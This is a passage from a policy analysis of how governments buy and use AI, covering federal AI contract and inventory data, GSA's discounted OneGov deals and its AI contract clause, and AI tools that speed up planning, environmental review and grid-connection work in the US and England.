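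Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal district judge ruled that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless". The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, and Bot Mutiny reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. The department moved its work before the courts had finished. A legal victory may therefore come too late to restore the tool, much as Palantir's came years after soldiers had wanted its software.

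The military had adopted the models widely, and withdrew them over who could set limits on their use, not because the money ran out or the models performed poorly. Michael said that military users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better". They may have, but Michael was on one side of the dispute, and the department has published no comparison of users' work before and after the switch.

The episode also gives the causal claim a little support. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on any single company's model, and made using several models a priority. Dependence on an edge tool had therefore changed how the department wanted to buy. But the switch itself required a lot of central authority, and a soldier who had built a useful routine around Claude had no say in it.

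### The failures that leave no history

Looking only at winners such as Palantir and SpaceX makes outsiders seem much more powerful than they are. Both companies are famous partly because they won, and both had rich founders, expensive lawyers and products that went on to succeed. A company that lost its protest and left the defence market would have had little reason to publicise the story, and software that a battalion tried for a month and then dropped is unlikely to be written about.

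Secrecy makes this worse, and can hide successes as well as failures. Militaries may also know less about their own results than outsiders assume. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Defense Department was one of four agencies that didn't require staff to collect lessons from their AI purchases. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office that oversees weapons testing to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although it later recovered some staff. With fewer testers, the department may field new systems sooner, but it will find it harder to tell which ones work.

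Researchers could correct some of this bias with existing records. GAO publishes its decisions on contract protests, including the ones that companies lose. Researchers could collect every protest that relied on the 1994 preference for commercial products, then check what each agency eventually bought.

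## What spending records, inventories and purchasing rules show

Records that cover a whole government can correct some of this bias, because agencies have to list their dull and abandoned projects as well as their successes. The US federal government has two such records for AI, contract data and an annual inventory of AI uses, but neither measures benefits.

### What the contract figures count

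Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) identifies federal AI contracts by searching contract data for keywords. The table combines figures from two later articles by the same researchers, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) and *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
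| AI contracts | 961 | 1,743 |
| Agencies with at least one | 23 | 28 |
| Money obligated | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Obligated share of potential value | 15% | 8% |

Obligated money is what the government has legally committed. A contract's potential value is its ceiling, the most that agencies could spend if they placed every order it allows. Treating the $91.8 billion as spending would overstate the government's commitments almost thirteenfold. An agency may set a high ceiling because it expects to buy a lot, or just to avoid negotiating another contract later.

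Even so, commitments grew more than tenfold in two years. The number of contracts didn't quite double, so the average commitment per contract rose from about $0.7 million to $4.1 million.

Some of that growth may come from changes in how people describe contracts. A keyword search misses AI inside an ordinary software subscription, and it can count a large contract in which AI plays a small part. If officials start adding "AI" to descriptions because their leaders favour it, the total rises even if agencies buy no more AI. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from a market-research service, counted $5.6 billion of AI obligations over three years and growth of only 6%. Its average of about $1.9 billion a year is nearly three times the $675 million in the table for 2024. The two counts cover different periods, but such a large gap suggests that the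 total depends heavily on how an AI contract is defined.

The boom is also concentrated in the Defense Department, which had 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9% of the potential value. All the other agencies had 424 contracts with a potential value of about $1.1 billion, including $138 million at the health department and $45 million at NASA. Their contracts averaged $2.6 million each, compared with $69 million at Defense. The researchers found AI contracts at only 28 of 441 federal agencies.

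### What the inventories count

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the inventory of AI uses. The inventory excludes the Defense Department, so it hardly overlaps with the contract data, and dividing the spending by the number of uses would not give a valid cost per use.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines four stages for each AI use in an agency's inventory. A use is listed as pre-deployment once the agency starts developing or buying it, as a pilot during limited tests, as deployed when it is in regular operation, and as retired for one year after the agency drops it. The inventory may therefore include AI that staff can't use yet or no longer use.

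Brookings found that nearly 60% of the AI uses whose stage was known in 2025 were pilots or in pre-deployment. About 9% had been dropped, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, which leaves roughly a third in regular operation. Other agencies could learn a lot from the abandoned uses, but OMB's form doesn't cover why an agency stopped. It has a field for the expected benefits of each use but none for the benefits the agency actually got.

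Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the inventory's growth as 105%, from 1,757 uses to 3,611, while Brookings gives 69%. Both give the same 2025 total, so their 2024 figures must differ. A 69% rise implies about 2,140 uses in 2024, a count that may include uses some agencies reported late.

NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the smaller increase. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from more complete reporting, especially of research projects, and not from a major change in use. Without NASA, growth falls from 69% to about 50%. Other agencies may also have reported more completely, so the real growth could be even lower.

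The inventory can also undercount the most widespread uses of AI. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses as a group, from drafting documents to unlocking a phone by face recognition. A chatbot that 10,000 people use every day may therefore appear only once, just as a model that one laboratory is still testing would. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70% of staff at the federal personnel office use language models.

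AI adoption depends heavily on an agency's size. Brookings found that large agencies listed an average of 211 AI uses each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. Small agencies do less, so they can be expected to have fewer uses, but they also have fewer people who can run a pilot.

Some of the listed uses help the people at the top control what happens below them. FedScoop reports that one part of the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. This fits what Kraemer and King call reinforcement. The tool probably works faster than a person reviewing the documents, but whether that counts as a public benefit depends on one's view of the orders.

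OMB requires precautions such as testing and monitoring for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. In the 2025 inventory, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about these precautions. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI, and around that time some removed the high-impact label from their uses. They may have been correcting mistakes, or they may have been avoiding the requirements, since relabelling a use is much easier than testing it.

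### How few uses have spread widely

Other governments also have many more pilots than widespread uses. The early-stage projects that the OECD described come from its 2025 review of 200 government uses of AI, which also found that governments struggled to expand successful pilots. The OECD chose its examples to illustrate different functions of government, so they can't show what share of all projects fail to spread. But governments are happier to talk about successes, so the collection probably favours them, which makes the finding more convincing.

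The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It found few examples of successful large-scale AI adoption across government, and no systematic way of gathering what departments had learned from their pilots. Old technology was part of the problem, because AI tools are hard to connect to systems that can barely exchange data with other systems. The committee reported that an estimated 28% of central government systems were outdated in 2024.

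These findings only slightly weaken the modest form of the timing claim, because a pilot can benefit the people it serves. They are stronger evidence against the expectation that a good tool will spread on its own. If no one collects the results, other offices may not know there is anything to copy.

Outside suppliers seem to matter more as projects mature. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed US AI uses whose origin was known, but only about half of those not yet deployed. Perhaps agencies can build a prototype but need a company to make it reliable. Agencies may instead be getting better at building AI themselves, in which case more of the deployed uses will have been built in-house in a few years. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because agencies didn't give the origin of most uses.

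### The one-dollar deals of 2025

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other US agencies, tried to remove price as an obstacle. In April 2025 it launched OneGov, a programme of government-wide deals made directly with technology companies. That August it reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) lists prices from $0.47 to $1 per agency.

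By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, though this doesn't show how many used them. GSA (2026) credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. If GSA means the discount from the normal price, the figure overstates the savings, because it includes subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price.

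The deals spared agencies much of the work and delay of purchasing by letting them order from contracts that GSA had already negotiated. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, partly because approvals can take up to a year. By then, they said, what the agency is buying is no longer innovative.

Using an existing contract can save time, but its terms may not suit the new purchase. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract for an AI tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long to meet the agency's deadlines. The existing terms didn't let the agency require the supplier to test improvements to the tool after the award. The agency also couldn't share the results of an AI damage-assessment tool with state partners, because it hadn't obtained the necessary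 data rights. In both cases an edge use could bring benefits under the existing rules, but a poor contract limited them. Better terms would have helped, and neither problem obviously needed a central reform.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the low prices postponed the real cost. Staff spend months building projects and habits around one product, and by the time the discount ends, the agency no longer wants to switch. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in, since people may keep using a product even where moving their data would be technically easy. Federal purchasing rules also warn about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract.

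A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could weaken an agency's bargaining position. Suppose 10,000 employees would each need eight hours to move to a rival product, and an hour of their time costs $60. Switching would cost $4.8 million. If the rival is $10 a month cheaper per person, the agency would save $1.2 million a year and need four years to recover the cost. The current supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than its rival and keep the customer. If the two products work in nearly the same way, each employee might need only an hour to switch.

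The renewals offer a partial test. In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting on 1 October. Agencies would get 50% off the normal price and pay for what they used, with no minimum order. The discount is much smaller than before, as Tillipman had predicted, but without a spending commitment an agency can leave more easily than it could under a long subscription. Paying by use also makes budgeting harder for offices that must plan well over a year ahead, because costs rise with use.

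In contract data from before the renewals, Dawson and colleagues found that large firms such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton dominated the total value of AI contracts, although 87% of suppliers had only one or two contracts. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* that Palantir, which once had to sue the Army to compete, now benefits from a Pentagon memo that skips the usual justification for buying without competition. An outsider that forces its way into an institution may not make it easier for other outsiders to follow.

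Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, defends shared contracts. She argues that agencies negotiating alone duplicate work, end up with different terms and lose the bargaining power of the whole government. NHS hospitals duplicated work in this way when they repeated one another's checks on chest-scan tools. Her argument is persuasive for small agencies. An office with five AI uses is unlikely to have a lawyer who specialises in data rights, and OpenAI has little reason to rewrite its terms for so small a customer.

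GSA could get most of that advantage without depending on one company if it negotiated shared terms with many suppliers. It took a small step in that direction in October 2026, when it signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Agencies would still need some staff who knew how to use more than one product. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, search engines that lost out to Google.

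### How GSA wrote a rule for AI suppliers

Meanwhile, GSA was trying to standardise AI suppliers' obligations to the government. On 6 March 2026 it proposed a clause for its Schedules, the catalogues of pre-approved suppliers from which agencies order. It sought comments through its routine contract-update process instead of formal rulemaking and allowed only two weeks, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that, after an outcry from contractors, GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause.

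A second draft in June concentrated on large language models and the data that agencies put into them. According to PubK, the government would own its data, and suppliers couldn't train models on it and would have to report security incidents within 72 hours. The draft also included concessions to suppliers, such as trade secret protection and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ended a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

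The draft drew more than 75 comments, many of them critical. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed several changes but wanted a phased start and less paperwork. The larger dispute was about who should be responsible for a model that one company builds and another sells. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports two objections. Nvidia said the draft put duties on developers who publish a model for anyone to download and may never see government data. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, said it couldn't take responsibility for how those models behaved, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

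Both companies had a commercial interest in lighter duties, but they identified a real difficulty. If no one in the chain is responsible, an agency has nobody to hold to account when a model gives bad advice. If the seller is responsible for everything, it may stop offering models it didn't build, which would leave the agency with fewer to choose from.

At the end of September GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its standard regulation for a whole category of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Its main provisions are as follows:

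- The supplier must make reasonable efforts to have its model give accurate, objective answers to factual questions, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- The supplier must tell the government within seven days about a change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less truthful, or that degrades its performance.
- The main contractor must use its best efforts to vet AI subcontractors. It passes duties on to them only if they handle government data.
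- The government can test the model for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

A supplier can change an AI product after an agency has tested and approved it, a problem that older purchasing rules hardly had to consider. The seven-day notice deals with this, but the clause leaves the supplier to judge whether its new model is materially worse, and the supplier may not know how well the model does an agency's particular job. An agency would be safer if it kept a set of its own past cases and tested each new version on them.

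Stakeholders were mostly relieved by GSA's changes to its AI acquisitions clause. Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that the test for ideological content could let officials decide what counts as ideological.

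### Whether the purchases caused the rules

On a simple reading, this history supports the causal claim, because agencies bought chatbots in 2025 and GSA changed its purchasing rules in 2026 to deal with them. The clause is a central reform under the definition used here, though a narrow one, since it applies to new contracts across GSA's buying programme.

Some purchasing reform came before the AI deals. In March and April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to consolidate their purchasing in GSA and to prefer commercial products. GSA founded OneGov in response, and the AI deals came after that, so central reform helped bring in the tools. An OMB memo in April 2025 had also told agencies to include contract terms on data, ownership and dependence on suppliers, similar to those in the clause. The purchases probably made these rules more urgent and more detailed, but they didn't start the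 process.

The evidence of influence on the wording is clearer. Nvidia had argued that duties should apply to whoever handles the data, and the final clause imposes duties only on subcontractors that handle government data. Tillipman had proposed a test for when records of an agency's AI use could reveal how it works, and the final definition closely resembles that test. But both proposals concerned what suppliers owe the government. None of this evidence shows that an office succeeded with AI and then persuaded GSA to change how agencies hire, budget or make decisions.

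The clause is also easy to avoid. It doesn't cover contracts that the Defense Department writes under its own rules, and some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA if the terms were too burdensome.

Agencies' chief AI officers may be a better example of AI changing lines of authority. According to Denford and colleagues, Biden's administration set up a council of these officers in 2024 because it expected AI to spread and wanted to coordinate agencies' separate efforts. The officers have some real power, since OMB's rules let them waive a required precaution for a particular AI use if they put their reasons in writing. Scattered edge uses may well have helped bring about these arrangements. But the council mostly advises, and under Trump it is smaller and now concentrates on speeding up adoption, which looks like reinforcement again.

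### Using AI to do the purchasing

These deals and rules all concern buying AI, and there is much less evidence about using AI in purchasing. One long-running example is ALICE, which Brazil's federal auditors use to scan newly published tenders for signs of fraud or error. Auditors can then question a tender before a contract is signed, when mistakes are easier to fix. They often report the value of tenders that agencies suspended or cancelled after such checks, but this isn't the amount saved, because an agency may still need to buy the same thing later. ALICE also doesn't change which officials decide whether to award a contract.

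AI that evaluates the bids themselves is more contentious. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, August 2026) reports on a losing bidder's lawsuit accusing the US Army of improperly using AI to award a contract. The Defense Department increasingly uses AI to evaluate bids. The accusation isn't evidence that the AI made a mistake, and there are no published measurements of whether such tools choose better suppliers or choose them faster.

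Faster scoring may save only a modest amount of time, because it does not shorten the approvals, and a lawsuit could easily add back the time saved.

An agency could safely test bid-scoring software on competitions that have already finished. It could hide the results, have the software score the old bids and compare those scores with the panel's. If a winner went on to deliver late or go bankrupt, the agency could check whether the software had ranked that bid lower. The test could show that the software identifies bad winners, but not that the bidders it preferred would have done well, because the agency can't know how losing bidders would have performed.

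## What before-and-after reports from infrastructure show

Offices that grant permits and connect power plants to the grid have published more figures on AI and speed than purchasing offices have. Most compare how long one task took before and after the office started using an AI tool.

In England, planning officers in three councils have tested PlanAssist on householder applications (requests to extend or alter a single home). *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports the results for its developer, Google DeepMind. *Extract evaluation* reports a test by the UK government's Incubator for AI of Extract, a tool it built to turn old planning documents into data. In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* describes tools it built for the Energy Department to speed up environmental reviews. pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters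 collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) covers SUGAR, software for studying how new power plants would affect the grid. MISO, which runs the grid across 15 midwestern and southern states, uses SUGAR.

| Tool and task | Reported change in time | Who reported it | What the tool leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract: digitising a planning record | 40% to 55% less | The team that built it | Deciding applications |
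| PlanAssist: assessing a householder application | Up to 58% less | Its developer | Site visits, the neighbours' right to comment, the decision |
| PermitAI: researching past reviews | About 50% less | The laboratory that built it | New field surveys |
| PermitAI: sorting public comments | 94% less on average | The laboratory that built it | Deciding how to answer them |
| PermitAI: drafting sections of a review | Up to 15% less | The laboratory that built it | Field surveys, the decision |
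| SUGAR: repeating a large grid study | From nearly two years to 10 days | A federal energy commissioner | Permits, construction |

Each figure covers a single task, so none of them shows that a whole approval got faster.

### Turning old planning documents into data

Extract handles three kinds of document: those for conservation areas (districts whose historic character a council protects), tree preservation orders, and Article 4 directions, which require owners to apply for permission for work that wouldn't otherwise need it. An officer who digitises one by hand finds the map in the document, matches it to a modern map, traces the protected area or trees, and types in the names and dates. Extract drafts all of this from a scan, and the officer then checks the draft against the original and corrects it.

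The speeds the government advertises cover only the draft. Computer Weekly's *Government tests experimental AI for housing* gave 40 seconds, The Construction Index reported three minutes, and the evaluators measured an average of two minutes. By hand, a record takes between 15 minutes and two hours. But officers need another five to 20 minutes to correct even a good draft, and about a third of the drafts aren't good. The evaluators assumed that a bad draft saves no time, so roughly:

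overall saving = share of good drafts × saving on a good draft

If two-thirds of drafts are good and each good one saves 75% of the time, the overall saving is about 50%. A council with 600 records would need 260 hours instead of 515, or 26 minutes a record instead of about 51.

The real saving could be larger, because officers can often reuse part of a bad draft. It could also be smaller, because the evaluators tested Extract on 413 documents that councils had already digitised, and those not yet digitised may be older and harder to read. The evaluators also timed only a few users in test sessions, and they say their confidence in the savings is low.

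A council gets this saving only once. *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, a government press release from June 2026, says Extract will sharply cut the 250,000 hours a year that officers spend checking these documents. But the evaluators measured how long it takes to digitise a record, not how long it takes to look one up later. If all 348 planning authorities saved 255 hours each, the total would be about 89,000 hours. Even that is too high, because councils have already published 20% to 25% of their records.

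Adoption has been quick but is still at an early stage. By mid-June 2026, 50 authorities were using Extract and had processed more than 1,000 documents, according to *Extract is here* (2026) by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team. That is about half a percent of the documents in England.

Faster decisions would depend on other software that uses the data. The Incubator for AI's *Building better planning* says that modern planning software has cut overall processing time by 45%, and MHCLG Digital's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) reports a 40% time saving in pilots at four councils. Neither figure shows how much of the saving came from digitising old records.

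### Permission to extend a home

When a householder application arrives, the council checks that it is complete and usually gives neighbours 21 days to comment. A planning officer looks up the rules and past decisions that affect the property, may visit it, weighs any objections and writes a report. Then an officer or a committee of councillors decides.

PlanAssist helps with much of the desk work. Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, describes how it checks the documents, flags conflicts with planning rules, summarises past decisions and public comments, and drafts a recommendation for the officer, who still makes the judgement.

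The reported cut of "up to" 58% is a maximum, and it applies to assessment time rather than the applicant's wait. If an officer spends five hours on an application that takes eight weeks, a 58% cut saves about three hours. O'Malley points out in *Here's how the government is using AI* that councils have a fixed number of officers, so if they use those hours to clear a backlog, applicants could get decisions weeks sooner. But the saved hours won't speed up an application that is waiting for neighbours to respond to a consultation.

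The government hopes to cut the wait from eight weeks to four, and its long-term goal is to process routine cases almost instantly, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). Four weeks is possible under the existing rules, though it leaves only a week after the 21 days neighbours have to comment. Near-instant decisions would require the government to change the consultation rule. PlanAssist could therefore bring a useful benefit before central reform, but not the largest one ministers have in mind.

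The government has already changed another rule, laying regulations in June 2026 for a national scheme that moves decisions on small applications, such as larger extensions and loft conversions, from committees to officers. The rules were due to take effect at the end of October, the same week that Google DeepMind published its results. Quinn (2026), writing for Liberal Democrat councillors in *Campaign Pack*, objects that the rules greatly limit the influence of councillors and residents. The scheme came too late to explain savings in the earlier pilots, but it could speed up decisions in the 12 councils that get PlanAssist next. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that gain would look like an effect of the software. The effect of the scheme may be small, because officers already decided most small applications.

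Central reform also helped the government buy PlanAssist. The Procurement Act 2023, which came into force in 2025, allowed the buyers to judge working prototypes as well as paperwork. They invited bids in November 2025 and awarded the £8.2 million contract in February 2026, moving much faster than most of the NHS networks that bought chest-scan tools.

The ministry's next step gives the causal claim a little support. In November 2026 it began consulting on England's first mandatory standard for the data in planning applications. MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) says a standard would give developers of AI and other digital tools a reliable foundation. But inconsistent forms were already slowing officers down, which would be reason enough for the standard without AI.

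### Environmental reviews in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. For the largest projects, an agency asks the public which issues matter, surveys the site, drafts an environmental impact statement, takes comments on the draft, answers them in a final version and then decides. Other laws may require it to consult specialists on endangered species, water or historic buildings.

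PermitAI saves the most time on sorting comments, where the answer is often easy to check, and much less on drafting. The laboratory tried the comment tool in more than ten real cases at four agencies and found that it sorted comments much as specialists did. For drafting, ExecutiveGov reports that the laboratory worked with OpenAI to test AI agents on 102 cases from published impact statements, with tasks designed by 19 specialists. The fieldwork for those statements was already complete, so the test couldn't show whether AI would shorten it.

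A 94% time saving can matter very little to the project's developer, as the bottleneck formula shows. If staff spend two weeks of a two-year review sorting comments, the tool saves 13 days, less than 2% of the total.

In 2023, the year the Energy Department started PermitAI, Congress also set a general deadline of two years for an impact statement and limited most statements to 150 pages. Shorter statements take less time to write, with or without a model. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations on environmental review, and agencies rewrote their own procedures. If the average review takes less time in 2027 than it did in 2022, the difference won't show how much PermitAI contributed.

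### Rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires

Local building permits raise the same problem. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles County began piloting eCheck, a tool from the company Archistar that compares building plans with local rules. LA County (2025) describes it as part of an "express lane" for people rebuilding single-family homes.

A homeowner normally submits plans to officials, who check zoning, structure, fire safety, energy use, wiring and plumbing, then send back corrections. eCheck looks for errors in zoning and in features such as stairways, smoke alarms and room sizes. As of January 2026 it couldn't check structural, energy, mechanical, electrical or plumbing plans, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026). In the City of Los Angeles, which ran its own test, homeowners could use the tool before they applied. There it would mainly help by catching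 mistakes early and avoiding a round of corrections.

Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* quotes one customer who reported a 54% cut in the time between submitting a plan and clearing it, and another who saved roughly 50% on zoning. The 54% figure is a better measure than most because it seems to count the days an applicant waits. But Archistar sells the platform and chose the quotations, and neither quotation mentions Los Angeles.

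California had also suspended some of its environmental and coastal rules for people rebuilding after the fires, months before the pilot began, so quick permits in the burned areas are poor evidence that eCheck speeds up permitting. Owners with a permit still have to find the money and a builder.

### Connecting power plants to the grid

Companies that want to connect power plants each send the grid operator technical data and a deposit. Engineers add the proposed plants to a computer model of the grid, look for lines that would overload, choose upgrades and divide the cost among the companies. Some companies drop out when they see their share, which can force the engineers to redo the study. The remaining companies sign an agreement, then get permits, order equipment and build.

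SUGAR automates the first phase of this study at MISO. It builds the models, finds the overloads, selects upgrades using written engineering rules and allocates the costs. Commissioner David Rosner wrote that SUGAR had reproduced a manual study with "largely similar results". ESIG (2025), an association of energy specialists, reports a 99.2% match between the software's results and previous analysis.

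The reduction from nearly two years to 10 days is by far the largest in the table, but it came from repeating a study that MISO had already finished. By then, engineers had presumably collected the data and settled many of the arguments. Live studies have gone less smoothly. RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* reports that MISO's 2022 and 2023 groups of projects fell behind schedule again while MISO was working to produce results with the new process.

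MISO changed its rules too. In January 2025 federal regulators let it cap the size of each year's queue. *MISO Interconnection Updates* (Westphal, 2024) gives the proposed limit as half of peak demand in each region. Fewer projects would make a study easier even if engineers did it all by hand. MISO also created a temporary fast track, through which it promises some projects an agreement within 90 days, according to S&P Global. That speed comes largely from letting selected projects use a separate process.

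At PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, reform came before AI. PJM began using new connection rules in July 2023 and announced its partnership with Google and Tapestry, a Google-backed grid project, in April 2025. The rules require companies to pay more up front and prove that they control a site. By August 2026, PJM had cleared its old backlog and expected to study new projects in one to two years, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026).

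PJM now uses Tapestry's tool HyperQ to help review applications. According to gentic.news, Tapestry claims the tool processed all 811 applications in less than an hour. PJM took 14 weeks after applications closed to announce which 715 had qualified, so reading the files was probably a small part of the review. PJM plans to evaluate the tool's effect during the current cycle.

Even a much faster study may not bring electricity sooner. Projects with a total capacity of 51 gigawatts have signed agreements with PJM, but many have stalled over state permits or equipment, or their owners aren't building them. PJM connected only about 2.1 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At that rate, connecting the 51 gigawatts would take about 24 years.

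### When applicants and objectors use AI too

Applicants can also use AI, which could cancel some of these gains. In *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI*, ibercovich describes working with an Oregon county that had no AI, while its residents could use it to fill in forms and request records. The essay argues that governments have long kept demand down by making applications tedious and that AI removes this barrier, which is Hammond's overload argument applied to permits.

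People who object to projects can also use AI. In 2025 a British service called Objector began offering AI-written objections to planning applications. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), a paper on sorting public comments, says that US environmental reviews are attracting more comments and that people now use generative AI to write them. It doesn't say how many are AI-written.

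Total numbers of applications are a poor substitute. The UK government put planning applications in England at around 350,000 a year in June 2026 and at more than 500,000 in November, a gap that probably comes from different definitions. In *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications*, Badii, Datta and Kulka (2026) found that the number of homes proposed in early-stage applications rose 107% in a year after England changed its national planning policy in December 2024. The rise doesn't prove that applicants were using AI, and Badii, Datta and Kulka warn that it doesn't prove the policy worked either.

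Offices can use AI to handle the extra text, but only up to a point. If an agency gets ten times as many comments and sorts each one in 94% less time, sorting them all takes 60% of the time it used to. But if every comment makes a different point that the agency has to answer, the work of answering grows tenfold. Identical form letters were easy to group, but a model can reword one complaint a thousand times so that the copies look like separate complaints.

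English councils have piloted AI on consultations about their local plans, which set out where building can happen (MHCLG Digital, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026). The tool in Greater Cambridge summarises submissions and looks for patterns across them, but planners still intended to read every one themselves (Cambridge City Council, *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations*, 2025). This is sensible, since an agency that misreads an objection may lose more time in court than the tool saved. But longer submissions will still take planners longer to read.

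Grid operators can deter speculative projects by demanding large deposits from the companies that submit them, but a council could hardly demand a deposit from a resident who objects to a neighbour's extension.

### What a sound study would measure

The table's figures come mostly from organisations that built the tools. These developers may have reported their results honestly, but they have an incentive to publish the best ones and can choose which tasks to time. The three English councils also volunteered to test PlanAssist, so their staff may have been unusually keen for it to work.

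The next 12 councils could provide better evidence if the housing ministry chose at random which of them started first. Researchers could then compare those councils with the ones still waiting. The new rules on committees apply across England, so they would affect both groups and explain little of any difference between them. Badii and colleagues have assembled records of about 19 million applications to 400 authorities, which could show the trends before the councils started.

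The main outcome should be the number of days from first submission to decision. Meeting the eight-week target is a worse measure, because councils can agree extensions with applicants and still count the decision as on time. Researchers should include incomplete and withdrawn applications, since a tool could appear to speed up decisions just by rejecting difficult cases at the start. They should also count the hours officers spend correcting drafts and the number of refusals overturned on appeal.

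A tool can improve an institution's work without making it faster. Online bidding in India produced better roads that were finished as late as before, and a study that measured only completion times would have missed the improvement. A planning tool might help officers treat similar extensions alike. Researchers could test this by giving the same past applications to several officers, with and without the tool, and checking how often the officers agree.

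PJM can't run a second grid without HyperQ, but it could have engineers review a random sample of the 811 applications by hand, without seeing the tool's results, and compare both the mistakes and the hours.

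## What the law and past court cases show about the obstacles

England's 21-day comment period for neighbours is a binding rule, but many other legal obstacles come from what officials believe or choose. They may think a law forbids something when it only requires care, or they may know the law allows it and still refuse. A small office can sometimes overcome a mistaken belief but not a statute, so whether AI helps before reform depends partly on which kind of obstacle the office faces.

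### How a flexible law becomes a rigid one

Pahlka's main example of the cascade of rigidity is the Federal Information Security Management Act, a US law on protecting government computer systems. It offers about 300 security measures, known as controls. Developers are supposed to pick the controls that suit their software and spend the rest of their time testing it, but Pahlka writes that approvers routinely make them apply all 300, which adds months or even years.

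The approvers have good reasons for this. Even a simple website needs signatures from several layers of managers, and most of them can't judge which controls matter. Suppose a manager thinks a shorter list has a probability *p* of leading to a security breach. A breach would do damage *B* to the manager's career, and the manager personally bears a cost *c* if the project is late. Insisting on the full list is the safer choice whenever:

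*p* × *B* > *c*

Someone else is waiting for the website, so *c* is close to zero and even a tiny risk is enough. One manager who reasons this way can send the team back to the full list, which leaves less time for testing and may make the software less secure.

Pahlka simplifies the rules a little. The controls come from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gives each system a starting list based on how much harm a breach would do, so teams never had a completely free choice. But the catalogue does let teams adjust the list, and they lose that freedom as the rules pass down the hierarchy.

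Hiring has a similar problem. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in Pentagon software, then applied for a job there. A human resources officer didn't recognise the programming tools on his CV and rejected the application. The law requires agencies to hire on merit and doesn't stop experts from assessing candidates, but agencies use experts so rarely that many officials believe it is illegal. When the US Digital Service and the federal personnel office tried letting experts assess candidates, they got better hires.

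These two cases need different solutions. A letter from a government lawyer could correct the mistaken belief about hiring, but it would do less for a security manager who knows the law but is safer refusing. For the security manager, someone senior would have to agree to take the blame if something went wrong, which a department head could do without new legislation. Pahlka's examples are anecdotes from someone who campaigns for change, so they don't show how common either problem is.

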